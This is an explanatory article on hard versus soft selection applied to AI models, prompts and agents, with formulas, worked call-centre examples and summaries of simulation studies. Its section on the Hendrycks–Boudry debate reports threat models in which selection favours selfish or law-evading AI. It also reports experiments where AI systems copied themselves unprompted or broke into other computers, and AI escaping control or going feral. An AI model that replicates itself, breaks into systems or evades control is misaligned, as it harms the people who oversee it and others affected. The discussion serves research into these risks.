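# Hard and soft selection among AI systems: when success depends on beating rivals

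## What hard and soft selection are

Hard selection and soft selection are terms from population genetics. Selection is hard when an individual's success depends only on its own quality, and soft when places are limited and success depends on how the individual compares with others competing for them. The distinction also applies to anything that exists in several versions, some of which spread while others disappear. This includes AI systems, because developers copy some models and retire others, and customers switch between products.

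Two flower beds with 100 seedlings each show the difference. The first has growing space for only 50 adult plants, so the 50 tallest seedlings survive. The second has space for all 100, but a frost kills every plant below a fixed hardiness, and the 70 seedlings that happen to be above it survive.

Suppose a gardener had replaced the 20 worst seedlings in each bed with excellent ones. In the frosty bed, 90 plants survive instead of 70, and the newcomers don't affect the other plants. In the crowded bed, still only 50 survive. The newcomers take 20 of the spaces, so the seedlings that used to rank 31st to 50th now die, although nothing about them has changed. The frost is hard selection, and the crowding is soft selection. Each growing space is a slot, meaning one unit of what the seedlings compete for, and the 100 seedlings competing for the crowded bed's slots form a contest.

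### Fitness and crowding

The absolute fitness of a type, W, is the number of copies it has after one step of time for each copy it had before. Bertram and Masel (2017), in *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness*, write this as n′ = Wn. If 40 plants of one type leave 60, then W is 1.5. Relative fitness is W divided by the population's average W. A type's share of the population can grow while its numbers fall. For example, if the average W is 0.5, a type with a W of 0.8 has a relative fitness of 1.6, so its share grows by 60% in one step while its numbers fall by a fifth.

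Density regulation is any process that slows a population's growth as the population becomes more crowded. It must happen eventually, because no population can keep growing at a constant rate. Mallet's *The struggle for existence* traces the simplest version back to the nineteenth century. In this version, the growth rate per head is r − αN, where r is the growth rate without crowding, N is the number of individuals, and α is the amount by which each additional individual lowers the growth rate per head. Growth stops when N reaches r/α.

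Soft selection requires a shortage of places and differences in individuals' ability to win one. Density regulation can occur without soft selection, because crowding can affect every individual equally. If the crowded bed killed 50 seedlings at random, it would still end with 50 plants, but there would be no selection.

### The puzzle behind the terms

Hard and soft selection were modelled mathematically before they were named. In 1953 the geneticist Howard Levene described a population that is regulated locally, within each of several habitats. Each habitat supplies a fixed proportion of the next generation's parents, however many of its young have died. In 1955 Everett Dempster considered a population that is regulated globally. All survivors go into one pool, so a habitat with more survivors supplies more parents.

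Whether selection is hard or soft affects which types last. Suppose seeds scatter evenly between sun and shade, type A has a survival rate of 100% in sun and 20% in shade, and type B has 50% and 40%. If all survivors go into one pool, A averages 60% against B's 45% and takes over. If sun and shade instead each supply exactly half of the parents, both types persist. When B is rare, nearly all its neighbors are A, and B survives at half their rate in sun and twice their rate in shade. Its relative success averages 1.25, so it spreads. The same calculation gives 1.25 for A when A is rare.

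Bruce Wallace introduced the terms "hard" and "soft" selection in 1968, and returned to them in 1975, to address a problem with genetic load. Genetic load is the amount by which harmful or second-best genes lower a population's average fitness below that of the best possible type. *Ecological Determinants of Mutation Load and Inbreeding Depression in Subdivided Populations* (Agrawal, 2010) traces the idea to J.B.S. Haldane, who calculated in 1937 that recurring mutation at a single gene lowers average fitness by twice that gene's mutation rate, however harmful the mutation is. A very damaging mutation kills its carriers and stays rare, while a mild one persists and does a little harm to many carriers. Added up over thousands of genes, the load can be large.

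By the 1960s, the estimated loss of fitness from genetic variation looked absurdly large. Richard Lewontin and John Hubby reported in 1966 that about a third of the genes they had sampled in fruit flies came in more than one common form. If selection was maintaining all that variety, every variable gene lowered the average fly's fitness, because some flies always carried the worse combination. If 2,000 such genes each lowered it by 5%, and the effects multiplied, the average fly would have 0.95 to the power of 2,000 of the best possible fitness, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. No fly lays enough eggs to make up for that, yet fly populations survive.

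Wallace answered that the calculation treats every selective death as an extra death. Most species produce far more young than there are places for, and most of the young will die whatever their genes are. In the crowded flower bed, 50 seedlings must die whether one gene or 2,000 genes affect height. The genes only determine which 50. A seedling has to beat its actual neighbors, not match the best plant that could exist in theory.

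Soft selection eliminates the extra deaths, but the harmful genes remain. Agrawal points out that it can even protect them when relatives live close together, because a plant with a harmful gene then competes mostly against plants with the same gene and loses little by having it.

### Two meanings of the same words

In 1975 Freddy Christiansen applied Wallace's terms to the models of Levene and Dempster, and the terms have had two meanings since. In the first, selection is soft if an individual's success depends on the quality of its competitors. In the second, selection is soft if population regulation is local and hard if it is global. *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection* (Wade, 1985) uses the second meaning. In Wade's soft model, selection leaves each local group's share of the population unchanged, while in his hard model that share changes with the group's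 average fitness.

The meanings often agree, but they can classify the same case in opposite ways. Suppose two fields fill 100 places between them, and plants in the north field are on average twice as good as plants in the south field. Under local regulation, each field fills 50 places. Under global regulation, the north fills 67 and the south 33, which Wade's usage would count as hard selection. By the first meaning, this is soft selection in one large contest, since the south field has lost 17 places purely because the north field is good. It would be hard selection only if the south field's number stayed the same whatever grew in the north.

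The first meaning is the useful one for AI systems, because developers and customers want to know whether one system's success comes at another's expense. How far the competition reaches is a separate matter, better called the scale of competition.

Agrawal gives a further reason not to infer soft selection from density regulation. Toad tadpoles grow up in small ponds with too little food. A mutation that slows a tadpole's feeding is under soft selection, because the damage depends on how well the other tadpoles in the pond feed. A mutation that deforms the legs is under hard selection, because deformed legs harm a toad whoever it grew up with. The pond and crowding are the same in both cases, so softness depends on the trait as well as the setting. His model also shows that selection on feeding becomes harder when most of the rivals for food belong to another species, because the quality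 of those rivals is fixed and they act rather like frost.

Bell, Kovach and colleagues (2021) give the modern statement of the distinction in *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection*. Under hard selection, an individual's fitness does not depend on what the rest of the population is like, and a population poorly suited to its environment can shrink a great deal. Soft selection, they write, generally influences "which, but not how many, individuals survive and reproduce". David Reznick illustrates soft selection with an environment that has a limited number of "ecological vacancies", which individuals must fill to survive or breed.

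Reed, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization*, modeled a population loosely based on salmon. There are 500 spawning slots. If 600 fish arrive, the model ranks them on a competitive trait and the top 500 spawn. If 500 or fewer arrive, they all spawn and there is no soft selection. Each offspring then faces hard selection, in which its chance of survival depends on how well a different trait matches the environment. The researchers also added outsiders, such as escaped farm fish, that were badly suited to the environment. Outsiders that competed poorly for slots did little damage, but those that competed well took the slots and spread their genes, which made the whole population less viable.

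Most real cases mix hard and soft selection. Reed and colleagues give the example of body size. A large body may help an animal keep warm, which is hard selection, and also help it drive off smaller rivals, which is soft selection. Selection can also be intermediate, with the number of places growing somewhat as the competitors improve, and a single number can express how soft it is.

### Why shares look the same either way

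A type's share p is its number of copies divided by the total number of copies in the contest. Bertram and Masel give the change in p over one step as (W/W̄ − 1)p, where W is the type's absolute fitness and W̄ is the average absolute fitness. The change depends on fitness only through the ratio W/W̄, so doubling or halving every type's absolute fitness doesn't affect it. This is arithmetic, so it holds under both hard and soft selection.

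Here are two AI coding assistants, each starting with 100 copies. Left to itself, A would double in a year and B would triple.

| | Copies of A | Copies of B | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After a year, with room for every copy | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| After a year, with 200 slots in all | 80 | 120 | 40% |

The share column is the same for both outcomes. With room for every copy, A has twice as many copies as before, and it would have had the same 200 if B had never existed. With only 200 slots, A has lost a fifth of its copies to B. Hard and soft selection therefore differ in the number of copies, and a falling share doesn't by itself show that a system has lost any. Similarly, news that an AI company's market share has fallen doesn't show whether the company has lost business.

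### What selection means for AI systems

Selection needs variation, some form of copying, and removal or at least unequal growth, and AI development has all of these. Models differ in their training data, size, cost and behavior. According to *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), features of one system can pass to another when people run a downloaded model as it is, fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose), reuse its design and data in a new model, or let one AI learn from another's behavior. Removal happens when a company withdraws a model, a customer cancels a subscription or a search program drops a candidate.

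Here, "copies" can mean the number of running instances, the computing time a system gets, the number of customers who use it, or the number of later systems that descend from it. The right unit depends on what is being selected.

The thing selected may be a model, one version of a model, or an agent's prompt, which is the standing instructions that tell a model how to carry out a job. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes development methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts and full models. He also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects among coding agents. The program picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. An agent's results on these problems largely determine whether it is later picked for modification.

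The unit can also be a company, and this may change the count considerably. When a developer replaces version 4 of its model with version 5, version 4's copies fall to zero, while the company's total may well rise. Designs also spread between companies. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that AI companies borrow freely from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. If a company lost all its customers in the same year that every rival adopted its training method, whether it had won or lost would depend on what was being counted.

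Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model), designs and training procedures, not on whole systems whose survival is at stake. He adds that a single product may use dozens of models, each only briefly. This is a good reason to choose the unit of selection carefully, but products still undergo selection because customers keep or drop them as wholes.

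### The dispute over natural selection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and several scientists have been arguing in print about whether any of this amounts to natural selection. The answer depends largely on what the word "natural" is supposed to add to "selection".

The argument began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, in the sense that they spread with little regard for people. Competition between companies and between countries drives this selection. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it does better on average, and rivals copy it. Hendrycks adds that the number of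 generations is what matters in evolution, and that AI generations can be very short.

Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development can meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so AI development can meet them even if engineers make every choice. But they object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is in charge. Dogs have also been through generations of selection, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way. Boudry and Friederich argue that current AI is domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. They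 don't claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves with no human control, would be a grave danger.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They are much less reassured by the breeder scenarios. The reason, according to a statement from HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers selected animals for traits that had no bearing on whether farmers could control them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which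 does. The statement adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favors whatever is best at escaping control, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

Boudry also quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues that the comparison with domestication assumes a central breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then shape what succeeds. To them this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require a central breeder. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through many separate choices, and selectors who want different things should push AI in many directions, making it less likely that one selfish type dominates. On intelligence, he points to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

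The point about many breeders is strong. The chess example is weaker because a chess program, unlike agents that write and run code, cannot act on anything beyond the board.

Boudry sent a shorter version of his argument to the journal that had published the paper, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by outward behavior, and that such tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. The experiments show that the systems can copy themselves, but blind selection would also require the copies to persist, vary and differ in their success. On testing, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged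 by outward behavior for thousands of years and knew nothing of genetics.

Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as dangerous, and both would stop people from releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close it is, and no one has a measure that would settle this. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that regulators cannot use the line between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

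Selection among AI systems can be hard or soft whether or not people do the selecting. A developer breeding prompts can start with 1,000 candidates and keep every one that solves at least nine out of ten test problems, which is hard selection, or keep the ten best, which is soft. In a market, selection is hard if customers buy every tool that pays for itself, and soft if a government awards a single contract. Blind selection also takes both forms. Boudry mentions Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. While most of the memory is empty, each program can multiply at its own rate, so selection is hard. Once the memory is full, a new copy has to replace an old one, and selection becomes soft.

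The distinction also bears on Hendrycks's argument that less scrupulous agents will outcompete the others because they do better. If a careful agent that doubles every year and an unscrupulous one that triples each start with 100 copies, the careful agent's share is under 2% after ten years. If there is room for every copy, the careful agent still has 102,400 copies and has lost nothing to its rival. If there are only 200 slots, it has three copies left. Either agent would have gained by holding the other back only in the second case.

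## Finding the slots and the rule that fills them

The careful agent and the unscrupulous one grow at the same rates whether there are 200 slots or room for every copy. Nothing about the agents themselves shows whether one will lose copies to the other. That depends on how the selection works, and five steps bring out the relevant facts:

1. Name the unit under selection and decide how to count its copies.
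2. Name the slot.
3. Find who or what sets the number of slots.
4. Mark the edge of the contest.
5. Write down the rule that turns performance into copies.

For example, a company might answer its phones with five AI agents that run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. The unit is a prompt and a slot is one phone line, so an agent that answers 28 lines has 28 copies. There are 80 slots because the manager has leased 80 lines. Only these five agents compete, because nobody else's agents can use the lines. The rule for filling the slots is whatever the manager does with the agents' test scores each month.

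Counting copies is harder when systems differ in size. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A model that needs eight times as much compute counts as eight instances. This unit makes sense when systems compete for compute, but not when they compete for phone lines, because a large model and a small one each take up one line.

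A slot has to be something that two systems can't use at once. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI and the evolution of institutions, says that, unlike the careers of human employees, "AI deployment is not subject to finite promotional opportunities". This is true of the software, since many departments can run the same model at once, but often not of the hardware. The same paper counts the processing power, memory and storage that a system receives as measures of its success, and these are limited.

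The third step is easy to get wrong because a limit can exist without affecting anyone. In the salmon model of Reed and colleagues, fish don't compete for the 500 spawning places until more than 500 arrive. Similarly, apps don't compete for places in a store with room for 1,000 if developers have submitted only 600.

The number of slots can also depend on the number of entrants. Frozen Evolution's *All types of selection can exist in two basic forms*, a web page on evolutionary biology, gives removing the smallest 25% of individuals as an example of soft selection. In a group of 100 animals, 75 survive. If the group also includes 100 tiny animals, 150 survive, including all of the original 100. Weak entrants therefore help the others under a percentage rule but make no difference when the number of slots is fixed. A developer who keeps the best tenth of all prompts should expect the same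 effect.

A contest includes all the systems that could take a slot from one another by performing better. If the phone company has two call centers with 40 lines each and never moves lines between them, it is running two contests. If the manager moves lines to whichever center gets better results, there is one contest for 80 lines. Agents at a rival company can't take any of these lines, but they can draw callers away. If the manager then gives up some lines, the rival's agents have reduced the number of slots without entering the contest.

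Writing down the rule requires separating performance from copies. *From Firms to Computation* lists accuracy, speed and user satisfaction under performance, and frequency of use and allocated computing power under fitness. The two can even be negatively related, since an organization may limit its use of a powerful system if it worries about safety or about depending on it too much.

### Four rules and one set of scores

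The manager tests the five agents on 40 recorded calls. Agent A handles 35 of them correctly, B 30, C 20, D 10 and E 5. Then a bad update lowers A's score to 15, while the other scores stay the same. The manager could be using any of these rules:

- Threshold: every agent that handles at least 25 test calls gets 40 lines.
- Ranking: the two best agents get 40 lines each.
- Fixed total: the agents divide 80 lines in proportion to their scores.
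- Own score: each agent gets four lines for every five test calls it handles.

The table gives each agent's lines before and after A's update.

| Agent | Score | Threshold | Ranking | Fixed total | Own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 35 → 15 | 40 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 28 → 15 | 28 → 12 |
| B | 30 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 24 → 30 | 24 → 24 |
| C | 20 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 40 | 16 → 20 | 16 → 16 |
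| D | 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 8 → 8 |
| E | 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4 |
| Total | 100 → 80 | 80 → 40 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 64 |

Before the update, the threshold and the ranking rule give the same results, and so do the fixed total and the own-score rule. Someone who saw only the starting numbers couldn't tell whether selection was hard or soft.

At the update, A loses lines under all four rules. Under the threshold and the own-score rule, no other system gains any, so selection is hard. Under the other two rules, A's competitors gain the lines it loses, so selection is soft.

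The two soft rules spread the gains differently. With a fixed total, every other agent gets a quarter more lines, while under the ranking rule C goes from nothing to 40 and B, D and E gain nothing. If A had dropped only to 21, it would still have ranked second, and the ranking rule would have left every agent's lines unchanged. A further drop of two points would then have lost A all 40 of its lines. With a fixed total, any drop in A's score gives all the others slightly more lines.

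A threshold is hard only if there is room for everyone who passes. If C improved to 25, the threshold rule would require 120 lines. A manager who could lease only 80 would have to divide them among A, B and C, and that division would be a soft stage after the hard one.

### A number for softness

The fixed total and the own-score rule are the two ends of a range. In between, a manager might give up some lines when the agents get worse, but fewer than the drop in their scores would suggest. One formula covers the whole range:

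copies_i = K · g_i / (Σg)^a

Here g_i is the performance of system i, Σg is the sum of all performances in the contest, K is a constant that sets the scale, and a is the softness, from 0 to 1. The formula is this reference's own summary, not an established law of population genetics. All the systems together get K · (Σg)^(1−a) copies. This total grows in proportion to Σg when a is 0 and is always K when a is 1.

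For the phone agents, Σg falls from 100 to 80. Choosing K so that each version starts with 80 lines gives the following results:

| Softness a | K | B's lines | All lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 24 → 24 | 80 → 64 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 24 → 26.8 | 80 → 71.6 |
| 1 | 80 | 24 → 30 | 80 → 80 |

In the middle row, B starts with 8 × 30 / √100 = 24 lines and ends with 8 × 30 / √80 = 26.8. When A's score falls, the number of copies of every other system is multiplied by (old Σg / new Σg)^a, which is 1, 1.12 or 1.25 here. For small changes, a 1% fall in total performance gives each of the others about a × 1% more copies. A's share after the update is 18.75% in all three rows, so estimating a requires data on numbers of copies as well as shares.

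The two ends of the formula match existing models. Kim (2025), in *Noncovarying storage effect*, gives the number of offspring per parent under both kinds of selection. Suppose a habitat has room for 100 individuals and holds 100, half of which carry a mutation that makes them 20% fitter. Under soft selection, an ordinary individual leaves 0.91 offspring and a mutant 1.09, and the population stays at 100. Under hard selection, they leave 1 and 1.2, and the population grows to 110.

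Kim's soft formula divides by the total weighted by fitness, 50 × 1 + 50 × 1.2 = 110, and the hard formula divides by the headcount, 100. Under hard selection, then, an additional neighbor can still reduce everyone's offspring by crowding them, but the neighbor's fitness doesn't matter. The example also shows that when types start with unequal numbers, g is a type's starting number of copies multiplied by the performance of each copy.

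Ranking rules don't fit the formula. They keep the total fixed, as a softness of 1 does, but no value of *a* gives 40 extra lines to C and none to B, because the formula always changes the copies of all the other systems by the same percentage.

Redefining performance solves this for the threshold but not for the ranking rule. For the threshold, g can be 1 for an agent that passes and 0 for one that fails. With K = 40 and a = 0, the formula then gives exactly the threshold column. Under the ranking rule, whether C gets a 1 or a 0 depends on how well A does, so g would no longer measure C's own performance. It is simpler to describe a ranking rule by its number of places and the lowest score that gets a place.

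### A market with a hard stage and a soft stage

Selection often happens in stages, and each stage needs its own classification. For example, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, and they differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

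An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the "accuracy" market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the "token" market, it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote, and there were no fines. An agent whose balance fell below zero was bankrupt, and the program removed it.

To fill the empty place, the program randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The language model then rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a new agent. The agents knew nothing about the payments and got no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules. In a neutral condition without money, the program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

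| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Replacements per round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where wrong answers were neither penalized nor given any extra reward. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, so the market drove out accurate agents along with wordy ones. Late prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

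The neutral condition matters because rewriting a prompt may change it in a consistent direction even without selection. Accuracy and token use both rose in the neutral runs, although neither rise was statistically significant. With those runs as the baseline, selection accounts for the change in accuracy in both markets and the fall in token use in the token market. The rise in token use in the accuracy market could have come from rewriting alone.

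The first four steps of the procedure are easy here. The unit is the prompt, since the model never changes. The slots are the 20 places in a run, and the experimenters chose that number. Each run is a separate contest. The fifth step produces two rules, one for removal and one for replacement.

Removal is by hard selection, because an agent's balance depends only on its own answers and tokens. In the accuracy market, a right answer earns 100 and a wrong one loses 400, so an agent breaks even by getting four out of five right. In the token market, it breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. These standards are fixed, so all 20 agents could meet them at once.

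Replacement is soft selection because it depends on rank. When a place opens, each of the five most profitable survivors has a one in five chance of filling it. The sixth has no chance, however profitable it is, unless one of the top five falls below it.

No agent ever went bankrupt because a rival did well. This is easy to miss when looking only at the population as a whole, because the number of agents is always 20, which suggests soft selection throughout.

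The hard stage also determines how many places the soft stage has to fill. At 94% accuracy, an average agent in the accuracy market gains 70 units a round, so bankruptcies become rare and even the most profitable agent has few chances to be copied. In the token market, bankruptcies kept opening places, and copies of the best agents filled them. An agent using the starting average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in its fifth round, and one using the final average of 160 would still lose 60 units a round and go bankrupt in its seventeenth.

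That helps explain why lineages disappeared so fast in the token market. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. But a shrinking number of lineages isn't enough to show selection. In the neutral runs, about 13 of the 20 founding lineages died out by chance, because copies of randomly chosen agents kept replacing other randomly chosen agents.

Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their market isn't realistic, since it uses a single model and its agents never trade or communicate. The most important simplification for hard and soft selection is that the program instantly refills every empty place. Without this, most founders in the token market would probably have gone bankrupt within a few rounds and left it almost empty. The experiment is good evidence that charging for one trait can change another. It can't show whether successful agents in a real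 market would take over the places of failed ones, because the program guaranteed that they would.

### A lottery for places

A second AI experiment also has a hard stage followed by a soft one. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred tiny language models that had each memorized a short program. When prompted, a model writes out the program, sometimes with errors, which are the mutations, and running the program trains a new model.

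Each of 100 models gets 40 trillion operations. Its own training uses some of these, and each offspring takes another trillion. The original model needs 15.6 trillion for training, so it can produce 24 offspring. Selection is hard at this stage, because the number of offspring depends only on how many operations the model's own training takes. All the offspring then go into one pool, and the program draws 100 of them at random for the next generation.

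The draw ignores quality, but it makes selection soft because a model's expected number of places depends on its share of all the offspring. If 99 models have 24 offspring each and one cheaper model has 30, the cheaper model can expect about 1.25 of the 100 places. If the others become equally cheap and also have 30 each, it can expect only one place, although it still has 30 offspring. If the pool contained fewer than 100 offspring, they would all get places and the soft stage would disappear.

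Over 16 generations, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92%. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to how little it trained, whether or not its offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

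Bell and colleagues state generally that soft selection affects which individuals survive but not how many. This holds only while there are enough viable candidates to fill the slots. Soft selection can favor a trait that wins slots but is useless afterwards, much as the escaped fish in Reed and colleagues' model won spawning places and then had poorly adapted young.

### Fixed and growing populations

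Many simulations of AI evolution keep the population size constant. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) kept the population at 24 agents in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The tournament began with two copies of each strategy, some of them classic rules and others played by language models.

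After each phase, the researchers divided each strategy's average score by the mean score of all strategies, squared the result and multiplied it by the strategy's number of copies. Squaring exaggerates the differences between strategies. They then rounded the results to whole agents and restored the total to 24 by removing agents from the lowest-scoring strategy or adding copies of the highest-scoring one.

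This update combines two of the rules above. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above the mean to earn a third copy from the squaring step, because 2 × 1.12² is about 2.5, the point at which rounding goes up. The final adjustment uses ranking, so a strategy can gain or lose a copy there only by being the best or the worst. A strategy's score also depends on its opponents, so rivals affect both its performance and how that performance is converted into copies.

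Other models let the population grow. In an example from Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Each copy that takes the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of new copies, and the rest leave none. A lineage whose copies always choose the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. In the lineage that grows fastest over the long run, 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule.

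That calculation doesn't include rivals, so selection is hard. When a lineage dies out, it leaves no opening for the others. In a simulation that refills every place, its extinction would give the other lineages more copies.

Models of growing populations often also divide by the total, which can make them look soft. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) follows two lineages with different behaviors and calculates their shares only after working out their numbers of copies, so the division doesn't affect either lineage's success. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) likewise tracks abundance and share separately. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, by contrast, the division helps determine how many copies each strategy gets.

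A growing population doesn't guarantee hard selection either, because when resources are abundant, one agent's success doesn't hurt the others. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents gather energy and can use it to reproduce. It reports that when resources were abundant, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps, with very few deaths.

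In *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated world of language-model agents, agents also reproduce by spending energy and die when they run out of it. No rule fixes the number of agents, but food disappears when an agent eats it, and some agents recorded that they took energy from others. The slots are units of food or energy, so selection can be soft even while the number of agents changes.

A scarce resource can also limit a population without making selection soft, as in one part of Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations. In ordinary times, each AI lineage grows at a rate that depends on its own behavior. Occasionally a failure hits all AI instances at once, and humans restore some of them, favoring those that have been helping people. Humans have limited capacity for this, and each restored instance receives the total capacity divided by the number of all AI instances.

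When the capacity is 100 and there are 200 instances, a restored instance leaves 0.5 additional copies. With 1,000 instances, it leaves 0.1. Lo and Zhao show that this dilution can eventually stop selection from favoring helpful behavior if AI systems can keep growing without human restoration.

Crowding therefore hurts every instance, but how its neighbors behave doesn't affect what it gets. If humans restore only 20 of the 200 instances, those 20 still leave 0.5 additional copies each, and 90 of the 100 units of capacity go unused. Within one such failure, this is hard selection in a crowded population. Selection would become soft if humans divided the whole capacity among the restored instances. The 20 would then leave five additional copies each, and each would gain from its neighbors' failure to qualify.

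## Testing whether one system's loss is another's gain

A simulation's program contains the rule for filling slots, but nobody has written down a market's rule. An observer therefore has to estimate how soft selection is from what happens to some systems when others change.

### The removal test

The simplest test is to remove one system and see how much the others grow. Suppose five equally good AI services have 100 customers each, and one shuts down. If selection is completely soft, the other four divide its customers and end up with 125 each. If selection is completely hard, they still have 100 each, and the fifth service's customers are left without a service.

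When one of N equal systems disappears, the softness formula predicts that each of the others grows by a factor of (N/(N − 1))^a. With five systems, the others gain 25% if a is 1, about 12% if a is 0.5, and nothing if a is 0. Conversely, if the others grow by 12%, then a is ln 1.12 / ln 1.25, or about 0.5. When systems differ in size, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^a, where s is the share of the system that disappeared.

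A rougher measure is the fraction of the lost copies that the remaining systems gain. If a is 0.5, the four remaining services gain about 12 customers each, or 47 in total of the 100 lost. The smaller the missing system, the closer this fraction is to a.

But removing a small system is a weak test. If one of 20 equal systems disappears, the others gain only about 5% even under completely soft selection, and ordinary weekly changes in use could hide such a small gain.

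Which system disappears also matters, and an average over the survivors can be misleading. Under the phone manager's ranking rule, only C gains if agent A disappears, and no agent gains if E does, although selection is just as soft.

Removing a system reduces crowding, which helps the rest even under Kim's hard-selection formula, so their gain doesn't prove that selection is soft. Replacing a good system with a bad one avoids this problem because the number of systems stays the same. If the others gain from the swap, the good system's quality was reducing their success.

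### Comparing groups

Often nobody can remove or swap a system, but similar systems compete in several separate groups. Contextual analysis is a statistical method that uses the differences between such groups. It came from the social sciences, and Heisler and Damuth applied it to natural selection in 1987. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, gives the equation, which in slightly different notation is

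w = c + b₁z + b₂Z + error

Here w is an individual's success, z is its own score, Z is the average score in its group, and c is a constant. The coefficient b₁ is how much w changes when the individual's own score rises by one point and the group's average stays the same. Similarly, b₂ is how much w changes when the group's average rises by one point and the individual's own score stays the same.

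Under hard selection b₂ is zero, because the quality of the others doesn't matter. If selection is soft and every group has the same number of slots per member, b₂ equals −b₁. Averaging the equation over a group gives an average success of c + (b₁ + b₂)Z. With equal slots per member, this average can't depend on Z, so b₁ + b₂ has to be zero. Goodnight (2005) describes in *Multilevel selection* how he and his colleagues worked out both cases in 1992.

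In this example, two call centers each have two AI agents, and every agent starts with 20 lines. The hard rule gives an agent one line for each test call it handles correctly. The soft rule gives an agent 20 lines, plus one for each correct call above its center's average or minus one for each correct call below it.

| Center | Agent's score | Center's average | Lines, hard rule | Lines, soft rule |
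| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| North | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| South | 20 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| South | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Suppose two agents each score 20. They get the same number of lines under the hard rule, but under the soft rule the one with the weaker colleague gets ten more. The coefficients on an agent's own score and its colleague's score are 1 and 0 under the hard rule, and 1 and −1 under the soft rule.

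For intermediate cases, −b₂/b₁ estimates the softness a. The softness formula implies that this estimate is good as long as scores don't differ much.

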